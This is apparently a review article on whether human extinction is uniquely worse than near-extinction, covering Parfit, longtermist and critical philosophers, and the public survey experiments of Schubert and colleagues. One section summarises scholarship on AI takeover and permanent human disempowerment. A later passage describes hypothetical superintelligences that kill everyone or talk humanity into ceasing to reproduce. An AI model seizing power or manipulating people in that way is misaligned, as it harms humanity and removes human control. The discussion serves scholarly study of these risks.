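# Is extinction uniquely worse than other catastrophes? Public and expert judgements

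## The question and the terms it uses

Human extinction is the death of all humans, with no descendants to carry on after them. Philosophers have argued for decades about how bad it would be, and psychologists have more recently begun to ask the public. Much of this work turns on one comparison: how much worse is it for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die? The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the comparison its usual form. On the last pages of a long book about rationality, personal identity and the claims of future generations, Parfit sets out three outcomes:

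- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive;
- a nuclear war that kills all of them.

Parfit takes for granted that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. He asks which of these two differences is greater.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, later named these steps the first and second differences. The first is the difference in badness between no catastrophe and one that kills most people, and the second is the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. Parfit thought the second difference "very much greater", because only extinction cuts off a future that could last a billion years. Many defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, agree.

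Parfit also wrote, without offering evidence, that most people believe the opposite. Psychologists have read this as a prediction, which can be tested by describing the three outcomes to members of the public and asking which difference is greater. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the first of these tests, Schubert (2018) separates the prediction from Parfit's ethical view. The distinction matters because Parfit could be right about what most people think and wrong about the ethics, or the other way round.

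People who care mainly about those who die have an obvious reason to give the opposite answer. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more than that. By that measure, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second.

### Bad, worst and uniquely bad

Three claims about extinction are easily confused: that it is bad, that it is the worst of Parfit's outcomes, and that it is uniquely bad. In the experiments, "uniquely bad" means only that the second difference is greater than the first. A person can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third.

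Suppose a doctor scores outcomes by the percentage of humanity that dies, so peace scores 0, a war that kills 99% of people scores 99 and extinction scores 100. The doctor thinks extinction is horrific and the worst of the three. But extinction is not uniquely bad for this doctor, because it scores only 1 point more than the war, which scores 99 more than peace.

If the doctor also minds that history would stop, and that nobody would ever again write music or raise a child, and counts that loss as 50 points, extinction goes up to 150. The second difference is now 51, still well short of 99, so the answer to Parfit's question does not change. It changes only when the lost future is worth more than 98 points, about as much as the deaths of nearly everyone alive. A respondent who chooses the first difference may therefore still care a good deal about the future.

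In symbols, write *B* for badness and set the badness of no catastrophe at zero. Extinction is uniquely bad when

*B*(extinction) − *B*(near-extinction) > *B*(near-extinction),

or, more simply, when extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction. The word "uniquely" suggests something grander than that. A person who thinks extinction slightly more than twice as bad and a person who thinks it a million times as bad give the same answer, and only the latter is anywhere near Parfit's "very much greater".

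The threshold also depends on the death toll. Schubert and colleagues lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% in their version, under which the doctor would need to value the lost future at only a little over 60 points. Respondents may show scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of people affected. If a respondent's concern rose with the square root of the toll, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would feel about 89% as bad as one that killed everybody, and the second difference would shrink.

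How bad extinction would be is also a different question from how much society should do about it. Under expected value theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the weight of a risk is its badness multiplied by its probability. Someone could therefore think extinction uniquely bad and still put hospitals first because they think extinction is very unlikely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) measure what they call the required likelihood, which is how probable a person says extinction must be before preventing it should be society's top priority. A low required likelihood suggests that the person thinks the stakes are very high, but it does not show which of Parfit's differences they find greater.

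Some philosophers dispute that extinction is bad at all, or bad in itself. Their reasons concern suffering, other species and the moral standing of people who do not yet exist.

### Recovery, and catastrophes short of extinction

A near-extinction catastrophe is an event that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. The condition about recovery is important, but Parfit's three lines do not include it. A 99% war today would leave some 80 million people alive. A reader who shares all of Parfit's values but suspects that these survivors would die out within a few generations may still say that the first difference is greater, because the 99% war would already end humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues chose a catastrophe that kills 80% of people to make recovery easier to believe in.

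*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of the ways AI could contribute to such outcomes, sets a fairly generous standard for recovery. Survivors must keep or regain the capacities that a viable human future depends on, which may take centuries, but they need not rebuild today's institutions or technologies. A society that has not recovered by some date may still be able to, so a claim that a collapse is irreversible needs more evidence than the severity or duration of the damage.

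An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into use. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts such events by the world that results: one without humans, one with humans but no civilisation, or one with a civilisation permanently stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples in which humanity survives: a nuclear war or pandemic after which people live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently.

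The death toll is thus a poor guide to whether an event belongs in the category. A war that killed 99% of people would fall outside it if the survivors recovered. A permanent world dictatorship could fall inside it having killed comparatively few. (People who use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as synonyms lose exactly this point.)

The word "permanently" in these definitions needs care. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though a revolt has about a 1% chance of succeeding. The best possible future is still open, so the loss is not strictly permanent, yet it would be odd to say that no existential catastrophe had happened. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.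 She deliberately leaves the size of that fraction vague and thinks 50% and 90% are both reasonable.

"Extinction" also needs defining. Humanity will end some day, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so people worry about an early end. The definition requires that humans leave no descendants, because there would be little to mourn if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species. AI complicates the definition. Greaves allows that intelligent, sentient machines could replace humans without any catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they had the properties that make human lives matter. It seems cleanest to treat extinction as a fact about humans, that they have all died and left no descendants, and to ask separately what a world of machines would be worth. Respondents who imagine such a world may well answer differently from those who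 imagine an empty planet.

### Survival without control

In Parfit's outcomes the survivors, where there are any, run their own affairs. Research on advanced AI has drawn attention to another possibility, permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain control over what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the population could be large, healthy and prosperous throughout, while lacking both influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment as long as people can still revoke the arrangement.

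In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise writers on the subject for often leaving "control" undefined. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control comes in degrees and at different levels, so a family may keep control of its household while its country loses control of its economy. Enough disruption could also make humans lose control without any AI system gaining it.

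Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes three forms that disempowerment could take. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future, though daily life might go on much as before.

None of this requires a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow route in which machines outcompete people in work, decision-making, art and companionship, weakening the feedback that kept institutions responsive to human needs. The paper also argues that this loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction, so the two outcomes are not entirely separate.

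Whether humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question from whether it will happen. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has a separate premise for each, one that AI systems will fully disempower humanity and another that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an opponent could attack either premise. Carlsmith concedes that people who are optimistic about the futures such systems would create will see a much smaller loss. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that the classification depends on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

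Disempowerment raises a second comparison, between losing control and dying, which differs in structure from Parfit's. Extinction includes all the deaths of a near-extinction catastrophe and more, so the ranking of Parfit's outcomes is mostly settled and the dispute is about the size of the gaps between them. But extinction kills everyone, while disempowerment takes control from people who go on living, perhaps for millions of years, so neither includes all the harm of the other.

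People can therefore disagree even about how to rank these outcomes. The doctor who counts deaths would give a loss of control in which nobody dies a score of zero, far better than a war that kills 99% of people. Someone who thinks a human future matters because humans shape it might consider the same outcome almost as bad as extinction. If people's lives were miserable enough, as in Ord's dystopia, a reasonable person could consider it worse than extinction.

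The definition of permanent disempowerment covers both living in comfort without power and being dominated by a cruel system, and there is little reason to expect respondents to answer the same way about both. If a survey question about losing control doesn't describe what life would be like afterwards, respondents have to guess.

### Lay people and experts

Lay respondents are members of the public whom researchers recruit without requiring any knowledge of the subject. Schubert and colleagues recruited members of the general public in Britain and the United States, and students at the University of Oxford. Coleman and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China. Many lay respondents come from online survey platforms, which reach a broad mix of people but do not perfectly represent a country's population.

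"Expert" is a looser term that covers several kinds of people. Some are moral philosophers who work on the value of the future. Others study particular dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Schubert and colleagues also sampled people they call existential risk mitigators, who name reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through online groups on the topic and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They selected these people for their priorities and did not test their knowledge.

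Being able to forecast a catastrophe does not make someone an expert on how bad it would be. A virologist may be able to estimate the probability of a pandemic that kills most of humanity, but virology has no bearing on whether going from that pandemic to extinction would be a greater loss than the pandemic itself. Conversely, Bales observes that philosophers are often poorly placed to judge how likely an AI takeover is, but better placed to say what disempowerment would mean. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of losing control draws at least partly on professional knowledge, but their view that losing control would be nearly as bad as dying is a moral judgement, which needs reasons like anyone else's.

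The separation is not perfect, because judgements of badness rest partly on facts. Specialists may know more than the public about whether survivors could rebuild, or what it would be like to live in a future under AI systems, and a change of mind on either could change a person's answer to Parfit. Coleman and colleagues suggest that where the public and the experts disagree, the public may hold a misconception, or the experts may have failed to engage with a public concern. Evidence can at least begin to show which it is when they disagree about probabilities, but nobody has a measurement of how bad extinction would be to check either side's answer against.

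## What philosophers say about the gap between near-extinction and extinction

Parfit defended his answer in a few lines about how young civilisation is and how long the Earth will stay habitable. Longtermists have since filled in the steps. Their argument that the second difference dwarfs the first needs four premises:

- the future could be very long and hold far more people than are alive now;
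- most of those people would have good lives;
- adding people with good lives makes the world better;
- humanity would recover from a near-extinction catastrophe and so would still have almost all of that future.

If all four are true, the loss from a near-extinction catastrophe is the lives of those who die in it, plus a setback that is short compared with what follows. Extinction also prevents everything that would have come afterwards.

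In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimates how much life the future could hold. He adopts Parfit's assumption that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, and supposes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) of about a century each. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including settlement raises his lower bound to 10³⁴ years of life.

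Suppose a catastrophe kills 80% of a world population of 8 billion, the share Schubert and colleagues used. The first difference, between no catastrophe and this one, is 6.4 billion deaths. The second, between this catastrophe and extinction, is the other 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, which is about 1.6 million times as large. The second difference is still about 78,000 times the first if we assume a much shorter future and use the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 estimate, cited in Torres (2025), *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Sagan estimated that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasted another ten million years.

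The sum treats a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, because Bostrom assumes that the values of lives add up and that a life's value does not depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. He adopts these assumptions for simplicity, without trying to settle whether they are right. Relaxing them somewhat does not change the conclusion. Someone who thinks a death is a thousand times as bad as a missing future life would still find the second difference about 1,600 times as large as the first. To reach a different answer, a critic has to reject an assumption outright or assume a vastly smaller expected future.

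### How long the future is likely to be

Thorstad shrinks it enormously. His objection is that 10¹⁶ is the number of lives there could be, and the number to expect may be far smaller. The model in *High risk, low reward* supposes that every century of human existence has the same value and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Added up over all future centuries, the expected future is worth

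(1 − *r*) / *r*

centuries. At a risk of 20% per century that comes to four centuries, and at 0.1% to nearly a thousand.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. His model also bears directly on Parfit's question, because extinction destroys the expected future. The table applies the model to the sum above, keeping Bostrom's billion people at a time and a catastrophe that kills 80% of today's population.

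| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future (centuries) | Expected future lives | Second difference as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 billion | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 billion | 16 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 1 trillion | 156 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 10¹⁶ | 1.6 million |

At a 20% risk per century, the first difference is greater than the second, though it would be smaller if future centuries held eight billion people instead of one billion. The risk has to be as low as about one in ten million per century to produce the original sum. This is awkward for longtermists, many of whom think the risk is high (Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six). Other things equal, a higher estimate of extinction risk weakens the case for Parfit's claim that the second difference is "very much greater".

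The expected value of the future rises a little if later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten of ours, then under a constant 20% risk of extinction per century the future has an expected value of 20 present centuries. If value grows with the square of time, the figure is 180.

The more promising reply is that the risk will not stay high. Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the means to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage them. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the expected future is worth about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period instead lasts fifty centuries, the figure drops back to about four, because humanity would almost certainly not survive it.

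Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. Predictions that humanity will grow wiser give little detail about how or how fast. One economic model has richer societies spending more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who think the risk is high blame technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few Martian colonists could stop a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

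Some critics think Thorstad is too sure of the numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that the expected future is small only if there is almost no chance of getting the risk down to almost nothing. A 1% chance of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives is an expected 10¹⁴ lives, which still makes the second difference about 16,000 times the first.

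This reply seems right. Nobody knows the risk in the year 5000, and when people average over their uncertainty, the optimistic possibilities dominate the result. But the large gap between near-extinction and extinction then depends almost entirely on a scenario that people who defend the gap may think unlikely. Someone who distrusts arguments that multiply small chances by enormous stakes has a reason to hesitate, even if they share all of Parfit's values.

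### Whether the future would be good

Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value. He adds that future lives could be considerably better than the average life today, which is often marred by disease, poverty and injustice. Torres is less hopeful, citing estimates that 1.2 billion people live in acute poverty, 735 million are malnourished and 50 million live in slavery. Torres also thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness.

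The factor of 10¹⁶ multiplies the value of an average future life, so if that value were slightly negative, the lost future would count heavily in favour of extinction. If a good future and an equally bad one of the same size were equally likely, they would cancel out, and the second difference would be only the last 1.6 billion deaths, a quarter of the first. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species are likely to reverse with time and eventually favour ending it. He expects only partial reasons to prolong it to remain, based on the attachments and projects of the last few generations.

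Even an optimist may give bad futures extra weight. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) examines Richard Pettigrew's argument that people who choose for others should lean towards the risk attitudes of the more cautious among them. His example is a lead hiker deciding whether a roped party should climb on in bad weather for a view. The hiker can't consult the others but knows that a few of them would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the party should descend. Humanity's survival is a much larger gamble that could lead to a long happy future or a long miserable one. Pettigrew concludes that a sufficiently cautious person who counts everyone's welfare equally might even have to favour extinction.

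Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the hiker's duty is better explained as a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that the rule is unworkable for future people, because the choice itself affects who will exist and how cautious they will be. Both points count against giving miserable futures extra weight. They also argue, on practical grounds, that someone who fears a miserable future would do better to work against threats such as permanent totalitarianism than to hasten extinction, and that trying to hasten it could bring the misery about. That is a good reason not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion, but it leaves open whether the future is worth having on balance, and the calculation depends on that.

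### Whether the unborn lose anything

Many philosophers reject the premise that adding good lives makes the world better. They think a good life is good for the person who has it, and someone who is never conceived is not there to miss it. Jan Narveson, one of Torres's examples, saw nothing bad in humanity dying out because everyone freely chose not to have children. If the missing lives don't count, the first difference is four times the second. Some people find Narveson's verdict incredible. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A less direct reply is that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but agony, although that child would also lose nothing by never existing. If the prospect of misery counts against creating someone, it is hard to see why the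 prospect of happiness should not count in favor, though some philosophers accept this asymmetry and try to justify it. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to arguments that assume nonexistence cannot harm merely possible people.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Critics have said less about the premise that humanity would recover, perhaps because it sounds modest. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would leave 1.6 billion alive. Torres reports estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species genetically, which range from 150 to 40,000, so the number of survivors alone would not prevent recovery. Even Thorstad, in a shorter version of the argument for a general audience, says that if 99% of people died, civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt".

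A likely recovery is not enough to support the million-fold ratio, though. If the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering, the catastrophe destroys a tenth of the future in expectation and extinction destroys the other nine tenths, so the second difference is about nine times the first. The ratio is about 99 with a 99% chance of recovery and about one with a 50% chance. It stays above a million only if the chance that the survivors fail to recover is below about one in three million.

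Longtermists can fairly say that Parfit's thought experiment may stipulate that humanity recovers from near-extinction, but that stipulation doesn't help us judge a real war. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes "unrecovered collapse", so on his account a war that kills most people is bad partly because humanity might never recover.

### Reasons that do not count future lives

If humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Several philosophers have tried to explain why that matters without adding up the welfare of people not yet born.

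The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now depends on their expecting others to come after them. A chemist, for example, may spend a career on a drug that no patient will take for forty years. Scheffler thinks that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. He also thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and extinction would end all singing, friendship and jokes at once.

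These two points bear on Parfit's question differently. People would feel the despondency only if they knew extinction was coming, so it adds almost nothing to the badness of a war that kills everyone in an afternoon. It would matter much more if humanity died out slowly, for instance through universal infertility, with nobody dying before their time. The conservative point applies however quickly humanity ends, because the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would still sing and make jokes.

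Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity itself is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a culture is, and that responding properly to this value includes being disposed to keep humanity in existence. This could make the difference between near-extinction and extinction large. If a fire destroys 99 of the 100 copies of a poem, the poem survives, but a fire that destroys the last copy destroys the poem itself. Frick allows that the reason to preserve humanity can give way if future lives would be very bad. He wants humanity to flourish, and sees no such reason to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on".

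Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, asks what this valuable thing is. She thinks few people would say on reflection that humanity is simply all the humans now living. The word seems to refer to something more like a corporate entity, separate from its members, and Frick does not settle what would count as its survival.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a different worry, about how much weight the extra value carries. Suppose that people will go on being born indefinitely, and that all their lives will be barely worth living. Frick and Scheffler would presumably prefer that to extinction. Now suppose that these lives are made slightly worse, one by one, until every life is barely not worth living. Fanciullo assumes that Frick and Scheffler would then prefer extinction. He asks at what point in the sequence their preference would change.

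If extinction becomes better than survival as soon as the bad lives outweigh the good ones, then humanity's special value is tiny, since a single barely bad life is enough to cancel it. If the change comes later, any particular point for it looks arbitrary. Treating survival and extinction as only roughly comparable over some stretch of the sequence doesn't help, because that stretch must also end somewhere. Fanciullo therefore prefers to explain the badness of extinction by the welfare of future people alone, which always gives a definite answer.

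He admits that this does not show the rival views to be false, and the same argument might also count against ordinary values. People who value both honesty and kindness cannot say exactly how much hurt justifies a lie, but few of them conclude that honesty has no weight of its own. Still, the missing weight matters for Parfit's question. For extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, the value of humanity would have to outweigh 4.8 billion deaths, and neither Frick's theory nor Scheffler's gives a way to tell whether it does. Fanciullo's alternative does, but only by relying on the disputed sum.

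### Philosophers who find no further loss

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She works within contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals have standing to reject a principle, and the unborn and civilisation are not among them, so only the last two reasons remain. On this view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result.

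Contractualism is a theory about which acts are wrong, whereas Parfit asked which outcome is worse. A contractualist could consistently think that a world without people would be a terrible loss but that it would wrong no one. So Finneron-Burns's conclusion doesn't strictly contradict Parfit's, though it makes a large difference in badness between near-extinction and extinction much less relevant to how we should act.

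To assess how bad extinction would be, Torres separates going extinct from being extinct, much as people separate dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views, including Parfit's, also count the absence of humanity afterwards as bad, while pro-extinctionist views count it as an improvement. On a graph where a catastrophe's badness climbs with each death, the line would level off at the last death for an equivalence theorist, rise sharply for Parfit, and turn down for a pro-extinctionist.

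Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. On the simplest version, the first difference in an 80% catastrophe is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so the answer to Parfit's question is plainly the first. But Torres adds that extinction could be worse to live through than other disasters, because the dying would know that nothing and nobody would remain. If this knowledge made each of the 8 billion deaths more than 1.6 times as bad as a death in a catastrophe with survivors, extinction would be uniquely bad even if the empty world afterwards counted for nothing.

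The 2025 paper applies the three views to an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In one scenario, it kills everyone within a week and uses the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. All three camps would consider this horrific. In another, it persuades everyone, through good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it, but further-loss theorists would still see an enormous tragedy. Torres, who is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone, uses the scenarios to show that people who agree the killing would be horrific may disagree about almost everything else.

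Philosophers may not mean the same thing by extinction. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres points out that, under this definition, humanity would survive if a machine killed every human being and carried on alone, provided the machine counts as intelligent life. Someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* and someone who cares about intelligent life could both sign a statement against human extinction while wanting quite different futures.

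Pro-extinctionists are a minority, and nearly all of them reject killing as a means. David Benatar, the best known, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. The dispute between equivalence and further-loss views divides philosophers who all regard a war that kills everyone as an atrocity, and individuals do not always keep the same view. In 2013 Peter Singer wrote with Beckstead and Matthew Wage that the absence of future generations is the worst thing about extinction, far worse than billions of painful deaths. Torres reports that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since then. Philosophers are therefore divided, and one school holds that the gap between near-extinction and extinction is very large. Members of the public who choose the first difference disagree with that school but agree with many other philosophers.

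## Experiments that ask the public to compare near-extinction with extinction

Philosophers quoted Parfit's prediction about what most people would judge for more than thirty years before anyone tested it. Schubert and colleagues published the first tests in 2019, and their experiments still provide nearly all the direct evidence on how the public compares near-extinction with extinction.

The first study tested whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 143 (78%) called it bad when the only other answer was "not bad". On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, participants' average ratings were 6.0 for the need to prevent extinction, 5.7 for a moral obligation to do so, and 5.4 for the idea that funding work against extinction is more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care.

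Two more questions concerned premises of the longtermist argument. On average, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present if humanity survived (4.5, where 4 meant equally good), and were close to neutral about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Answers to both questions varied widely. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51, which is strong for survey answers. The belief that adding happy people makes the world better was less strongly correlated with how bad they thought extinction was, at 0.22.

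### The wording and the two steps

The main experiments used an edited version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because they thought the pleasant associations of "peace" might distort the answers. They left out his nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify a cause, and they lowered the death toll in the second outcome from 99% to 80%.

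Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last, the order Parfit assumed, went on to a second page. There they saw the outcomes again and said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

The researchers ran the task with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 existential risk mitigators. They registered their plans for the British and American studies publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They also randomly assigned each participant to one version of the task:

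- The control version is the plain one above.
- In the zebra version, the catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilization version, 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children, and nobody is killed.
- The salience version keeps the human deaths and adds a paragraph about long-term consequences.
- The utopia version describes a long and wonderful future that humanity will have unless it dies out.

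The Oxford students and the mitigators saw only the control and utopia versions. The table gives Schubert and colleagues' results as the share of participants who chose the second difference, which counts as finding extinction uniquely bad. The shares include only participants who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk mitigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
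| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not run | not run |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not run | not run |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not run | not run |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

In all three lay samples, a clear majority of those who answered the plain question chose the first difference, as Parfit said most people would. Every change to the wording moved answers towards the second difference, although the increase among Americans in the sterilization version was not statistically significant.

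(Two of the British test statistics in the published article are wrong, and both errors make the effects look weaker than they were. The chi-squared value for the zebra version, a measure of how far two groups differ relative to chance, appears as 8.82, but the counts give about 20. The value for utopia appears as 30.30, and the counts give about 119.)

### What a choice of the first difference means

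As the doctor's scores showed, a person can choose the first difference and still care about humanity's future. Counting in deaths instead of points makes it easier to see how much the majority in the control version could care about that future.

Suppose someone counts deaths linearly, so that two billion deaths are twice as bad as one billion. Let *N* be the number of people alive, and let *F* be the value of everything else that extinction destroys, measured in deaths. *F* can include future lives, and also art, knowledge or the survival of humanity for its own sake. In the 80% version the first difference is 0.8*N*. The second difference is the other 0.2*N* deaths plus *F*. Extinction is therefore uniquely bad for this person only if

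0.2*N* + *F* > 0.8*N*, or *F* > 0.6*N*.

With eight billion people alive, *F* has to exceed 4.8 billion deaths. In Parfit's 99% version it has to exceed 0.98*N*, or 7.84 billion.

Someone might think that losing humanity's future would be as bad as 4 billion deaths. For her, the first difference, between no catastrophe and one that kills 6.4 billion people, is 6.4 billion deaths. The second, between that catastrophe and extinction, is equivalent to 5.6 billion, because it adds 1.6 billion deaths and the lost future. She would choose the first, so the researchers would count her among those who do not find extinction uniquely bad, along with people who care only about the number of deaths. Yet she thinks extinction is nearly twice as bad as the catastrophe that kills 6.4 billion people. Someone who put the lost future at 5 billion deaths would choose the second difference and be grouped with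 Bostrom, who puts it at 10¹⁶ lives.

If the majority count in this way and expect the survivors to recover, their answer implies only that they value the lost future less than 60% as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Longtermist estimates of that future's value are vastly higher.

The control text also leaves open whether the survivors recover. Let *p* be the probability that they do. A near-extinction catastrophe then costs 0.8*N* deaths plus an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and the condition for unique badness becomes

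(2*p* − 1)*F* > 0.6*N*.

The table below shows how many deaths the lost future must equal before a person who counts this way chooses the second difference. It assumes a population of eight billion and includes two other death tolls for comparison.

| The catastrophe kills | Recovery certain | 90% chance | 75% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any loss above zero | any loss above zero | any loss above zero | no loss is enough |
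| 80% | 4.8 billion | 6 billion | 9.6 billion | no loss is enough |
| 99% | 7.84 billion | 9.8 billion | 15.7 billion | no loss is enough |

The last column is hard to interpret because, with a 50% chance of recovery, a committed longtermist who is pessimistic about farming after the catastrophe would be indistinguishable from someone who cares only about the deaths.

Lowering the toll to 80% thus makes the second difference easier to choose, because it has fewer deaths to outweigh and recovery is more believable. Only 23% of British participants chose it even so, and fewer still would probably choose it in Parfit's 99% version, which strengthens the support for his prediction. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the toll, so this remains an inference.

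Varying the death toll would also reveal much more about what people value. The teacher chooses the second difference when the catastrophe kills fewer than 75% of people and the first when it kills more. If researchers asked the question at 50%, 60%, 70% and so on, they could see where each person switches and roughly estimate how much that person values the lost future. They couldn't tell exactly how much someone values the future if that person values it at more than *N* deaths and expects recovery, because that person would choose the second difference at every toll. But they could still distinguish the teacher from the doctor, which they can't do with the published question.

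### Weaker sympathy for the victims

Schubert and colleagues had two main ideas about why most people choose the first difference. One was that people feel strongly for the victims, so the step from nobody dying to billions dying outweighs everything else. If so, more people should choose the second difference when the scenario evokes less sympathy for individuals. They wrote the zebra and sterilization versions to test this.

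They picked zebras because the species, unlike pigs or dogs, could vanish with little effect on humans. Schubert reasoned in his 2018 talk that people probably feel less for one zebra than for one human, but may still care a good deal about the species. The share choosing the second difference roughly doubled, from 23% to 44% in Britain and from 19% to 35% in the United States.

The result fits the explanation, but switching from people to zebras changes more than sympathy. People usually hear about endangered animals as species, so participants may have found it more natural to treat the end of the species as the main loss. Conservationists have also brought some endangered species back from very small numbers, so participants may have found it easier to imagine a recovery. Either would increase the second difference even if participants cared about each zebra as much as about each person.

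The share of people who still chose the first difference for zebras is also surprisingly high, at 56% in Britain and 65% in the United States. Perhaps most of them care more about the deaths of individual zebras than about the species. Another possibility is that some participants simply compared the numbers and picked the 80-point difference over the 20-point one. They would give the same answer about zebras, humans or anything else. An experiment could check this by describing the outcomes without percentages, for example by saying that a few scattered communities survive.

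The sterilization version is still about humans, but nobody is killed. If becoming infertile is a tenth as bad as dying, the second difference is greater as long as losing the future is worse than 0.06*N*, or 480 million, deaths. In Britain, 47% chose the second difference, twice the share in the control version. In the United States, only 29% did, and the ten-point rise over the control version narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, against a threshold of 0.05).

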